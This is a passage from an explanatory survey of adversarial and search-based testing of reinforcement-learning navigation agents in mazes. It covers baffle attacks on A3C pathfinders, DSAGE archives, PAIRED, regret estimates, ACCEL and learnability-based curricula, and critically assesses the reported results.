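The defence results are strong evidence that most of the baffles left a path to the goal. If the retrained agent reached the goal without passing through a wall, the attacked map must have been solvable. On 100-by-100 maps, 91.91% of the attacks succeeded, and retrained agents later neutralized 93.89% of those. So at least 86% of all the candidate baffles defeated the original agent while leaving a path that another A3C agent could use. The retrained agent also had to arrive within the time threshold, so that path can't have been extremely long.

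The attacks that still worked after retraining were mostly in parts of the band crowded with original obstacles. A baffle is most likely to close the last gap when obstacles are dense, so some of the remaining 5% or so may be impossible to defend against.

It is less clear whether the retrained agents had learned to go around walls in general or had learned one new route that avoids most of the band. Suppose the agent in the 10-by-10 example learns to go along the bottom row and up the right-hand side. That route leaves the band after two cells and returns to it only just before the goal. Most baffles across the band would no longer block the agent, so it would seem immune even if it couldn't handle a wall on its route.

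Chen and colleagues could have tested this by computing a new gradient band from the retrained agent's values and placing baffles across it, but they reused baffles designed for the old agent. They also don't report whether the retrained agent could still cross the original map, which it would need to do once someone removed the baffle.

The 93.89% is the share of old attacks that no longer stop or delay the retrained agent. Ilahi and colleagues describe it as precision in "detecting" adversarial examples, but the defence doesn't detect attacks or warn the agent that someone has changed the map.

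Wang and Liu got much more modest results from retraining. They first taught the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it had in the normal one, so that it would earn some reward to learn from. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on the normal kitchen and ten altered ones, five with chosen changes and five with random ones. Its average score under attack rose to 164, far above the 18 of agents given additional ordinary training but well below the 418 it scored in an unchanged kitchen. Training from the start on the same mixture of kitchens gave scores of 129 under attack and 368 without.

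The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with A3C path finding. An agent crossing a fixed map may need only one alternative route, while the cooks have to carry out a long series of actions around the misplaced objects. But Wang and Liu gave some agents more ordinary training, a control that Chen and colleagues lacked. Those agents remained vulnerable, so additional practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training an A3C agent longer on the clean map would show whether the attacked map was what helped.

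### Using a baffle to trigger retraining

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding*, later used the gradient band to make a system waste time retraining. They consider a system that retrains its A3C agent when the agent can't find a path, and continues until the agent finds one. The attacker triggers retraining by adding one short baffle. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, with baffles averaging 2.95 cells long.

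The result is a more convincing sign of a weak planner because the baffles are short. On open ground, a three-cell wall lengthens the best route by only a few moves, which shouldn't require long retraining. On a crowded map, though, even a one-cell wall can close a gap and force a long detour.

The 2018 defence results suggest that an attacker couldn't repeat this attack indefinitely with baffles from the same band. If retraining on one attacked map neutralizes about 95% of the others, an agent retrained after the first baffle would be protected from most of the rest. At the speeds reported in 2018, the time lost would be about four minutes on a 10-by-10 map and 24 minutes on a 100-by-100 map. To continue, the attacker would probably have to read the retrained agent's values and compute a new band after each round.

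A system with access to the full map could avoid even the first delay by switching to breadth-first search whenever its agent gets stuck.

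## Searching for mazes on which trained navigation agents fail

A tester who can't read an agent's values can still run the agent on many mazes and keep the ones where it fails. Drawing mazes at random is the simplest method, but it usually misses rare failures. If an agent fails badly on one maze in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random mazes has less than a 10% chance of finding such a failure. Search methods improve the odds by using earlier results to choose the next maze.

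Most of these methods redraw the whole maze instead of adding a few obstacles to a given map. Without an original map, we can't measure the increase in shortest-path length, but we can still measure planner excess.

### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for the 3D mazes on which reinforcement-learning agents do worst. The agents navigate from a first-person view, and an algorithm generates the mazes, so they must navigate layouts they have never seen. Such agents had recently matched human performance on this task, averaged over many mazes.

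The local search runs the agent on a set of candidate mazes, keeps those where the agent performs worst, edits some of their walls and runs the agent again. It needs only the results of the runs, so it works with any agent. It found mazes on which the agents failed to find the goal, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, DeepMind, 2019) reports that random sampling almost never produced a maze on which the agent had a high probability of failure, while the search did. The probability stayed high after the researchers removed many of the walls.

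The second finding is more useful for telling a weak planner from a hard map. Removing walls, the reverse of an obstacle attack, can't lengthen the shortest path if the start and goal stay in place. A longer route therefore can't explain why an agent keeps failing as walls are removed. A nearly empty maze also seems unlikely to be harder than the crowded ones the agent usually solves, although removing walls could make the goal harder to find for an agent that sees only what is in front of it, since an emptier maze can have more places to search and fewer landmarks.

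The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because it concerns average mazes. Two groups can have the same average and fail in different mazes. To show that a particular maze is easy for people, a tester has to put people in that maze, with the same view and time limit as the agent.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a search that learns from past runs which situations tend to cause failures. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as this search to find a failure in a driving simulator, and 3,100 times as many with a simulated humanoid.

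### Failures that transfer between agents

Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes discovered by searching for one agent's failures caused other agents to fail too, even some with significantly different architectures.

This makes black-box attacks easier. An attacker who can't run the target planner could train a substitute, search for mazes that defeat it, and use those mazes against the target.

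The cause of the failures is harder to infer from transfer, but Ruderman and colleagues suspect that the usual distribution of mazes is biased. If the generator rarely produces a certain kind of layout, agents trained on its mazes get little practice with that layout, whatever their architecture. A test set from the same generator would also contain few such layouts, so the agents' average scores would stay high.

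But hard mazes also transfer between agents, and unsolvable ones always do. Transfer is therefore evidence of a shared weakness only if the mazes are easy by some independent standard, which is why the simplicity of Ruderman and colleagues' mazes matters. A good check would be to train another agent on mazes from a different generator. If it easily solves the mazes that the others couldn't, they probably failed because of what they were trained on.

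A weakness can also be specific to one agent. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) reports that, in simulated houses, one agent's success rate fell by 28.5 percentage points when its target was visible from few places in the room. Another agent's rate fell by 37.3 points when it had to cover most of the route before the target came into view.

### The worst of many noisy results

An agent that samples its moves from a probability distribution may cross a maze on one run and fail on the next. The tester can only estimate its success rate on each maze, so a search for the lowest estimates will select some mazes where the agent was merely unlucky, along with those it often fails.

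Suppose an agent has a success rate of exactly 90% on each of 1,000 mazes, so that no maze is worse than any other. The tester runs it ten times on each. The probability of five or more failures on a given maze is 0.16%. For $m$ mazes, the probability that at least one shows $k$ or more failures is

$$P(\text{worst}\ge k)=1-\left[1-P(X\ge k)\right]^m,$$

where $X$ is the number of failures on one maze. With $m=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, this comes to about 80%. The tester will probably find a maze on which the agent seems to succeed no more than half the time, although its true success rate there is 90%.

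More runs per maze shrink the error but don't remove it:

| Runs per maze | True success rate | Typical result on the worst of 1,000 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 90% | 79% |

The remedy is to rerun the agent on the selected mazes with new random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) and report only the new results. In this example, they would average 90%.

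Rerunning takes little extra compute because it involves only a few mazes. Suppose that the agent's true success rate is 50% on ten of the 1,000 mazes and 90% on the rest. In ten runs on each maze, the agent will fail five or more times on about six of the hard mazes and one or two of the ordinary ones. A hundred fresh runs on each of these eight or so will separate the hard mazes from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, since the results will cluster around 50 and 90 successes. This adds about 800 runs to the original 10,000.

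A local search can make the problem worse. If it keeps a maze's old score from round to round, a maze with one unlucky set of runs can stay among the worst candidates until the search ends. Rerunning the surviving mazes in each round prevents this. A tester who then simplifies a maze by trying many wall removals, and keeps those after which the agent still seems to fail, is selecting on noise again, so the final maze also needs fresh runs.

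A planner that always takes its highest-valued move on a grid without randomness follows the same path every time, so one run is enough to establish a failure. But a failure on the worst of 1,000 maps doesn't show how well the planner does on the other 999.

### An archive of varied mazes

A search for the worst maze tends to return many versions of the same maze, because each new candidate is a small edit of an old one. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, instead collected mazes that differ in specified ways. Their method, DSAGE, builds on an older algorithm, MAP-Elites.

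MAP-Elites keeps its mazes in an archive, a table that holds at most one maze per cell. In the main maze experiment, a maze's column is its number of walls, up to 256, and its row is the average number of steps the agent takes, in bands of four steps up to the time limit of 648. A maze with 100 walls in which the agent takes 300 steps on average goes into column 100, row 75. The archive has 256 × 162 = 41,472 cells.

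The algorithm starts with 100 random mazes, where each square is a wall or empty with equal probability. After that, it picks a maze from the archive, sets ten random squares to random values, and runs the agent on the result. About half of those squares already have the new value, so a typical edit changes about five. A new maze enters the archive if its cell is empty or holds a maze with a lower score.

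A maze in this experiment scores 1 if it is solvable and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm therefore searches for a solvable maze to fill every cell, rather than for mazes that make the agent fail, and the cells near the time limit hold the failures. The archive can then include failures in both nearly empty and crowded mazes, while a search for the lowest success rate might never find both.

The agent came from ACCEL, a method that trains an agent on mazes that get harder as it learns. It sees only the 5-by-5 area around it in a maze of 16 by 16 squares, and at each step it either moves forward or turns. Results vary a lot between ACCEL agents trained with different seeds, so Bhatt and colleagues tried four and kept the one that did best on three standard test mazes. It reached the goal every time on all three.

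### Predicting the agent's behaviour

Bhatt and colleagues ran the agent 50 times on every maze they tested and averaged the results. To avoid spending those runs on uninformative mazes, DSAGE trains a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict what the agent will do. It works in a loop:

1. MAP-Elites fills a temporary archive, using the surrogate's predictions instead of real runs. It tries about 1.5 million mazes in 90 seconds.
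2. DSAGE divides this archive into blocks of 8 by 6 cells and picks one random maze from each.
3. The real agent runs on the chosen mazes, and they enter the real archive according to what it does.
4. The surrogate trains on the new results, and the loop starts again.

Real runs on one maze took 3.5 seconds on average. At that speed, testing 1.5 million mazes one after another would take two months.

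The surrogate makes its prediction in two stages. One network uses the layout to predict how often the agent will visit each square. A second network uses the layout and these predicted visit counts to estimate the number of steps. The visit counts are a useful intermediate result because the number of steps is essentially their sum.

Each method had a budget of 100,000 mazes. These are averages over five repetitions:

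| Method | Archive cells filled | Mazes tested to fill 10,481 cells |
|---|---|---|
| DSAGE | 16,447 (40%) | 33,930 |
| DSAGE without predicted visits | 14,205 (34%) | 42,817 |
| DSAGE without predicted visits or block selection | 11,740 (28%) | 85,329 |
| MAP-Elites with no surrogate | 10,481 (25%) | 100,000 |

DSAGE needed only a third as many tests as MAP-Elites to fill the same number of cells. Random mazes did significantly worse than any of these methods. No method could fill the whole archive, because some combinations are impossible, such as an agent crossing an empty maze from corner to corner in ten steps.

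Fewer tests didn't mean less time, however. Maze experiments took around 30 hours with block selection and four to five without it. The loop ran about 220 times with block selection and six or seven times without it, and each round required another search and more training. If the time was spread evenly over the tests, DSAGE needed about ten hours to match what MAP-Elites achieved in less than five. A surrogate should save time when the agent is slow to run, which is not the case in a small grid maze.

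The predictions were also rough. On a mixed collection of mazes, the surrogate's estimate of the number of steps was off by 97 on average. In a check on a full temporary archive, only 0.06% of the mazes belonged in the cell the surrogate had predicted, and the predicted and true cells were 53.8 cells apart on average. The surrogate predicts the number of walls almost perfectly, so most of that distance probably comes from the step count, which would mean an error of about 200 steps.

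Selection bias may explain why the error doubles. MAP-Elites fills the temporary archive by looking for mazes with unusual predictions, and a prediction is often unusual because it is wrong. Step 4 corrects these errors by adding the real results to the training data. To check that this correction was what helped, Bhatt and colleagues gave the versions without block selection the same total amount of training, but still only a few rounds of new data. Those versions improved only slightly and remained well behind.

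### What the archive revealed

Bhatt and colleagues show several mazes in which the agent's failure is hard to excuse. In one with very few walls, it gets stuck in the top half and never finds the goal. In another, it sees the goal several times but can't get around the large wall in front of it, much like the A3C agent facing a baffle. In others, it loops next to the goal. Yet it gets through a cluttered maze with several dead ends.

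The number of walls is thus a poor guide to how hard a maze is for this agent. The agent's limited view also does little to explain its failures. An explorer that backtracks from every dead end travels each passage at most twice. In a maze with 128 connected empty squares, it could visit them all in at most 254 moves, which leaves almost 400 steps for turning.

This agent had trained on a wide range of mazes, unlike Chen and colleagues' A3C agents, so its failures are better evidence that such training doesn't guarantee a general ability to get round walls.

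The average number of steps is an imperfect measure of failure because a run that never reaches the goal counts as 648 steps. If the agent reaches the goal in 48 steps on half of its runs and fails on the rest, its average is 348. A maze in which it always reaches the goal in 348 steps has the same average and goes into the same row. A tester would want to distinguish these cases, so the success rate should have its own column.

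Noise also affects where mazes are placed in the archive. For the maze with a 50% success rate, the average of 50 runs has a standard error of about 42 steps, or more than ten rows. Repeated tests of the same maze would put it in different rows, so part of the 40% coverage may reflect luck instead of real variety. Misplaced mazes also stay in the archive, because every maze in the final archives has a score of 1, which no later maze can beat. Bhatt and colleagues don't report rerunning the archived mazes on fresh seeds.

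This uncertainty matters more for claims about mazes in the middle of the archive than for the worst failures. An agent that fails all 50 runs could plausibly have a true success rate as high as 6%, but that would still count as failure.

The archive also doesn't measure how often the agent fails. It holds at most one maze per cell, no matter how common that kind of maze is, so the share of failures in it depends on how the researchers defined the cells.

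### Keeping generated mazes solvable

DSAGE's maze generator puts the start and the goal in the two empty squares that are farthest apart. If it considers only squares joined by a path, almost any layout becomes a solvable maze. The rule also moves the start and the goal whenever an edit changes which squares are farthest apart. An agent may therefore face quite different tasks in two mazes that differ by one wall, so a tester can't treat them as the same map before and after an attack.

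Later work from the same line of research repairs faulty layouts instead. This approach first generates scenarios without restrictions, then passes them through a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) combines the approach with a surrogate model. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes how a mixed-integer program repairs kitchen layouts for the game Overcooked by finding the smallest edit that satisfies a list of constraints.

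For a grid map, let $\hat x_i$ be 1 if the generator put a wall in square $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_i$ be the same for the repaired map. The program would solve

$$\min_x\sum_i|x_i-\hat x_i|\quad\text{subject to a free path from start to goal.}$$

If the only requirement is that a path exists, a simple search can find the route from start to goal that crosses the fewest walls and remove those walls. The full program is useful when there are other requirements, such as a fixed number of obstacles.

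The smallest repair isn't always unique, as this invented map shows:

```
 generated      repair A       repair B
 S . # . G      S . . . G      S . # . G
 . . # . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
 . . # . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
 . . # . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
 . . # . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
```

Both repairs remove one wall, so the program could return either one. If the agent can't move diagonally, the shortest path takes 4 moves after repair A and 12 after repair B. The tester therefore has to run the agent and compute the shortest path after the repair.

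*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* gives another reason to repair layouts. If a search uses its score to reward valid layouts, it can't also use it to reward other things, such as poor performance by the agent. Bhatt and colleagues' maze experiment had this limitation because its score recorded only whether a maze was solvable. With repair, the score could instead measure planner excess, and the search could keep the maze with the largest excess in each cell of the archive.

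### Training on what the search finds

Mazes on which an agent fails could also be used for training. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) tried this with a racing game. They trained a generative network to compress race tracks into a short list of numbers, so that a search could vary those numbers instead of individual pixels. The search found a rare track, full of sharp corners, on which the agent always crashed.

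They then gathered tracks on which agents crashed more than half the time and trained new agents only on those. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, but the reward also fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly. Some of the improvement may come from caution rather than better steering. The result may not carry over to mazes, where slowing down doesn't help an agent that is going round in circles.

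In the other game, four agents gathered resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The search found a layout of walls and widely spaced resources that cut the agents' average reward from 0.61 to 0.05. But resources that are far apart grow back slowly whoever gathers them, so perfect agents would also have earned less there. Without an estimate of the best achievable reward, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the agents playing badly.

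### Search-based testing in 2026

Recent work has focused on making searches more efficient and their results more reliable. Much of it varies starting positions and other environment settings rather than the layout of walls.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) introduces Priority Random Testing, a black-box method for testing agents that almost never fail. The method needs no surrogate model. For each environment parameter, the tester identifies the value that makes the task hardest, and the method tries those cases first. If they reveal no failures, it spreads the remaining tests evenly over the possible settings, because it has no information about where failures might be.

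Starting with the hardest tasks makes sense if agents fail where people expect them to. But Ruderman and colleagues' agents failed on mazes that looked easy, and a tester who began with long, winding mazes would have reached those only when testing an even spread of mazes. A tester also learns less about an agent from an early failure on a very hard maze than from one on an easy maze.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for settings, such as the agents' starting positions, in which a team of agents earns a low total reward. In each round, the algorithm combines and mutates the settings that led to the lowest rewards. One of the paper's definitions of failure is a reward below a low quantile of the rewards in ordinary validation runs, which makes failure rates comparable between environments with different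 reward scales.

If the threshold is the 5% quantile, about 5% of ordinary runs count as failures, even for a perfect team. A low reward can also result from a long route, as on the 7-by-7 map with the baffle. In a navigation task, searching for low rewards would therefore tend to move the start away from the goal, whether or not the planner makes more mistakes there. Searching for high regret instead would remove this effect.

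Several surrogate methods learn from failures that the tester recorded during training, which creates other problems. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that these records go out of date, since the finished agent may easily handle a situation that defeated it halfway through training. A search that starts from recorded failures can also return the same ones and count them as discoveries. *DreamTest* therefore runs the final agent again on each configuration and counts only new failures. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. On average, this surrogate predicted failures more accurately than the alternatives on all three benchmarks. The best combinations of it with a search algorithm also found more new failures on average under the stricter counting rule.

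## Training a second agent to place the obstacles

A tester can search for mazes that make the planner fail, or train a neural network to build them. Each success in training makes the network more likely to build similar mazes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the best-known method of this kind, PAIRED, which was designed to train navigators rather than test them. In PAIRED, an adversary builds mazes, the target planner practises on them, and the adversary has to find new weaknesses as the planner improves. A tester could also use the same adversary against a planner that has stopped learning, but the adversary should then have a different objective.

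### Building a maze one object at a time

The adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. It begins with an empty grid of 13 by 13 cells inside a border wall. Its first move places the start, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 moves picks a cell for a wall. Picking an occupied cell has no effect, so the adversary can end up building fewer than 50 walls. It sees the whole map so far, the number of moves it has made, and a list of random numbers that helps it vary its mazes.

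The agent that places the obstacles receives no reward until the maze is finished and the navigators have run. It then gets a single reward for all 52 moves, with no indication of which walls mattered.

Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through the grid cell by cell, choosing a wall, the start, the goal or nothing for each. Placing the start or goal a second time moved it to the new cell. The shortest path through the solved mazes averaged about 2 moves with this design and about 15 with the other. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary built too many impossible mazes. A simpler explanation may be that, if the four choices are equally likely, the start and goal both end up in the bottom row about 95% of the time, on average only four cells apart.

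The navigators see a 5-by-5 area in front of them and have some memory of what they saw earlier. A navigator that reaches the goal in $M$ moves gets a reward of $1-0.9M/T$, where $T$ is the maximum number of moves allowed, and one that doesn't reach it gets 0.

### Rewarding failure or regret

The simplest adversary earns more when the target earns less. If $U^\theta(\pi^P)$ is the return of the target's policy $\pi^P$ on map $\theta$, this "minimax" adversary maximizes

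$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[U^\theta(\pi^P)\right].$$

PAIRED adds a second navigator, the antagonist, which learns on the same maps. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the target's regret,

$$\text{Regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U^\theta(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U^\theta(\tau^P)\right],$$

where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are runs by the antagonist and the target. Both navigators run several times on each map, and the estimate compares the antagonist's best run with the target's average.

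Suppose there are three maps, each with a limit of 250 moves. On the first, which is open, the antagonist's best run takes 10 moves and the target always takes 20. On the second, which has a baffle, the antagonist's best run takes 25 moves, and the target reaches the goal in one run out of four, after 50 moves. On the third, walls surround the goal.

| Map | Antagonist's best return | Target's average return | Minimax reward | Regret reward |
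|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.964 | 0.928 | −0.928 | 0.036 |
| Baffle | 0.910 | 0.205 | −0.205 | 0.705 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary earns the most reward by sealing off the goal, but every planner fails that test, so the failure can't be used to identify weaknesses specific to the planner being tested. The regret adversary earns nothing for sealing the goal, because no planner could reach it, and earns the most by placing the baffle.

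Regret also favours simple mazes. If the antagonist needed 150 moves to get through a long maze and the target never arrived, the adversary would earn only 0.46, less than it earns for the baffle. Simple mazes are useful to a tester because a failure on one is harder to excuse.

On a deterministic map, the antagonist's best run can't beat the best possible return, so the estimate never exceeds the true regret, apart from noise in the target's average. If the estimate is clearly positive, the target does worse on that map than it could. If the antagonist also reached the goal, the map is solvable.

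### What the theory promises

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED minimizes the target's worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together do as well as they can against the target. They also prove that a target with the smallest possible worst-case regret solves every solvable maze, if any single policy can solve them all. Neither proof shows that training will reach such an equilibrium.

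The second proof also has a condition that the maze reward doesn't meet. Returns for success must differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. In the mazes, returns for success can vary by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1, while the gap to a failure is only 0.1.

Giving up on a maze whose best route takes 150 moves has a regret of 0.46, while taking 200 moves to reach a goal 10 moves away has a regret of 0.68. A target that abandons long mazes could therefore have a smaller worst-case regret than one that solves every maze but is sometimes slow. Replacing 0.9 with 0.4 in the reward formula would satisfy the condition, at least without discounting.

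### Results on unfamiliar mazes

Dennis and colleagues trained five sets of agents with each method and tested them on hand-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED's targets reached the goal in 40% of trials on a maze called Labyrinth and in 18% on one called Maze. Targets trained against a minimax adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random maps never reached the goal in either maze. PAIRED was also the only method whose solvable mazes kept getting longer during training.

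But the comparison with random maps was unequal. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED's adversary could place 50 walls, while the random maps were limited to 25. When they allowed both methods 50, random maps produced better navigators than PAIRED. With enough training, those trained on random maps achieved near-perfect results on most of the test mazes.

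Jiang and colleagues therefore used 25 walls for their main comparison, to make the problem harder. After 250 million training steps, the average scores on eight kinds of test maze were as follows.

| Source of training maps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Random maps | 0.4 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 |
| Random maps with replay | 0.5 |
| Random maps with replay, training only on replayed maps | 0.6 |

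A trained adversary thus did worse than no adversary. But these scores measure how much a navigator learned from the mazes, not how well the mazes exposed its faults. A navigator learns little from an adversary that keeps building the same simple maze, but that maze still reveals a clear fault if the target fails in it every time.

### Where the regret estimate fails

The regret estimate depends on a capable antagonist. If neither navigator can get round a baffle, both earn nothing, so the adversary gets no more reward for building it than for sealing off the goal. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that when the adversary and antagonist fail to coordinate, PAIRED minimizes regret only relative to the antagonist's policy.

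In PAIRED, the two navigators have the same design and practise on the same mazes, so they may well share weaknesses. Ruderman and colleagues found shared failures even among agents with quite different architectures. An antagonist trained on different mazes might reveal more of the weaknesses in the navigator being tested.

Dennis and colleagues tried to get a stronger antagonist by using whichever of two agents did better on each map, or the best of a larger population. Both versions did worse than ordinary PAIRED, perhaps because the adversary could no longer adapt its maps to one antagonist.

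The adversary is also hard to train. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The target drove badly even on easy tracks, and the tracks gradually became less complex.

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to fix PAIRED by rewarding the agents for keeping their choices varied and by using behaviour cloning, in which one navigator learns to imitate the other. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as replay-based methods.

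Some regret remains no matter how well the target learns. Suppose a corridor splits into two arms of 20 cells, with the goal out of sight at the end of one. A target that always tries the left arm first wastes 40 moves when the goal is on the right, giving a regret of 0.14. If it learns to try the right arm first, the adversary can move the goal to the left. The target does best by choosing an arm at random, but its regret still averages 0.07 on each map. The adversary can keep receiving that regret as reward even though the target has nothing more to learn.

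Positive regret does not always indicate a fault in the planner. Regret is measured against the best possible return on a map, and that return assumes a planner that already knows where the goal is.

### Replaying hard maps

Jiang and colleagues' Prioritized Level Replay is an alternative to training an adversary. It generates random maps, estimates the target's regret on each, and stores the maps with the highest estimates in a buffer. The target trains mostly on the buffer's high-regret maps, but also on some it hasn't seen for a while, because their estimates may be out of date.

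The original method also trains the target on the new random maps, while the more robust version runs the target on them only to produce a score. In the maze experiments, the robust version made half as many training updates, but its average after 250 million steps was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the original. When it ran for twice as long, and so had as many updates as the original, its average reached 0.7.

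There is no antagonist, so the score has to come from the target's own runs and value estimates. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the target has ever earned on the map and $V(s_t)$ is its value estimate at step $t$ of a run. Another, positive value loss or PVL, averages how far the run exceeded the target's expectations and counts disappointments as zero.

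If the target once earned 0.9 on a map but usually predicts 0.1, MaxMC gives the map a sensible score of 0.8. If the target always earns 0.9 but wrongly predicts 0.5, the score is 0.4, although the true regret may be close to zero. If the target has never reached the goal, $R_{\max}$ is zero, so the score is zero or lower unless the value estimates are negative. A map with a short free path can therefore look unpromising.

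Giving a low score to maps the target has never solved is useful in training, because many of them may be unsolvable, but in a test it would discard the most serious failures.

### Editing them

As the target improves, few random maps still challenge it, so ACCEL, the method introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), edits the maps in the buffer. It starts with empty rooms. Each edit adds or removes a few walls or moves the goal, and ACCEL keeps the new map if its estimated regret is high. Over many rounds, these edits turn an empty room into a complicated maze.

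This assumes that similar maps have similar regret. That is often reasonable, but adding one wall can close the last gap in a maze and make the regret drop to zero.

Agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of the standard test mazes. On much larger mazes of 51 by 51 cells, they reached the goal in 53% of runs, compared with 25% for agents trained with replay without edits. Agents trained with the other methods, including PAIRED, failed on the larger mazes.

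The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping the left hand on a wall. This rule works in the large test mazes because all their walls are connected. But an agent that followed it strictly would walk in circles around a free-standing wall. This may be why the ACCEL agent that Bhatt and colleagues tested could get stuck in a maze with very few walls. An attacker could test this explanation by adding free-standing walls of different lengths near the target's path.

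Editing is the closest of these methods to an obstacle attack. If edits could only add walls, and the start and goal stayed fixed, each new map would be an attacked version of the previous one. The tester could then measure how much each edit lengthens the shortest path, and the planner excess for each edit.

### Guided diffusion

Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, tried to get the benefits of a trained generator without PAIRED's lack of variety. Their method, ADD, trains a diffusion model to generate varied maps by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. It uses an estimate of the target's regret to steer these steps towards harder maps.

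*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) compared ADD with other methods on mazes. ADD, which steers generation directly by regret, took 45 hours for 20,000 training updates. ACCEL took 27 hours and produced the best navigators of the existing methods tested.

### Regret or learnability

Better generators are of limited use if the regret estimates are wrong. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked the estimates on simulated robots that use laser sensors to find their way around obstacles. They took one trained policy and collected 2,500 maps, with equal numbers from each of ten bands of success rate. They then compared the regret estimates with "learnability",

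$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the target's success rate on a map. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the target succeeds half the time. It is 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and zero when the target always fails or always succeeds.

MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and only a slight correlation with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but also gave high scores to many maps the target had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to poor value estimates, which are likely when a robot sees only part of its surroundings.

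Their method, Sampling for Learnability, skips the value estimates. By default, it runs the target on 5,000 random maps after every 50 updates, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and takes half of the training maps from that set. These runs can total 10 million simulator steps each time, so the simulator must be very fast. The method also assumes that each run either succeeds or fails and that the environment isn't random.

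The correlations come from a single policy, but another experiment gives more direct evidence that the main problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues trained robots on solvable maps chosen by their failure rate, $1-p$, which is close to true regret if all successes earn about the same. This worked as well as choosing maps by learnability. The method did poorly without information about which maps were solvable, because it favoured impossible ones.

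Even so, true regret isn't always a good guide for training. Rutherford and colleagues cite earlier work in which maximizing it made training stall, as could happen with the forked corridor.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose training environments other than mazes, citing the weak correlations that Rutherford and colleagues found.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

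TRACED builds on ACCEL but scores maps differently. It adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts what the target will see next, and it gives priority to maps that seem to help the target on other maps. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's average success rate on 12 test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and training took about 6% longer.

The results on larger mazes are less clear. On the 51-by-51 mazes, TRACED reached 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL reached 20% after 20,000, with spreads of 23 and 25 percentage points over ten training runs. Even if those spreads are standard deviations, the seven-point difference is smaller than its standard error. In the earlier paper, ACCEL reached 53% on mazes of this kind. Cho and colleagues used fewer parallel workers, which may partly explain ACCEL's lower result, but results on these mazes evidently vary a lot.

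In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) returned to a trained adversary and changed both its task and its reward. Their generator, DEGen, builds the maze while the target explores it, filling in new cells as they come into view and before the target moves again. This lets it receive a reward for each part of the maze instead of one for the whole maze, and it doesn't waste effort on areas the target never sees.

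The new regret estimate, maximized negative advantage (MNA), measures losses over stretches of a run where the target's prospects got worse. Suppose the target's value estimates over three successive steps are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, with no reward along the way. Ignoring discounting, the target lost 0.5 when its estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.2. MNA is the average of such losses over the run, or zero if the target has never solved the map.

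Mead and colleagues trained eight navigators with each method and tested them on eight hand-designed mazes. In a harder version, the navigators had to find a key and unlock a door. The table gives the average success rates by size of training maze.

| Training method | Plain, 13 by 13 | Key, 13 by 13 | Key, 17 by 17 | Key, 21 by 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that builds the whole maze first, MNA | 0.34 | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |
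| Random maps | 0.76 | 0.52 | not tested | not tested |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | not tested | not tested |
| Replay, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
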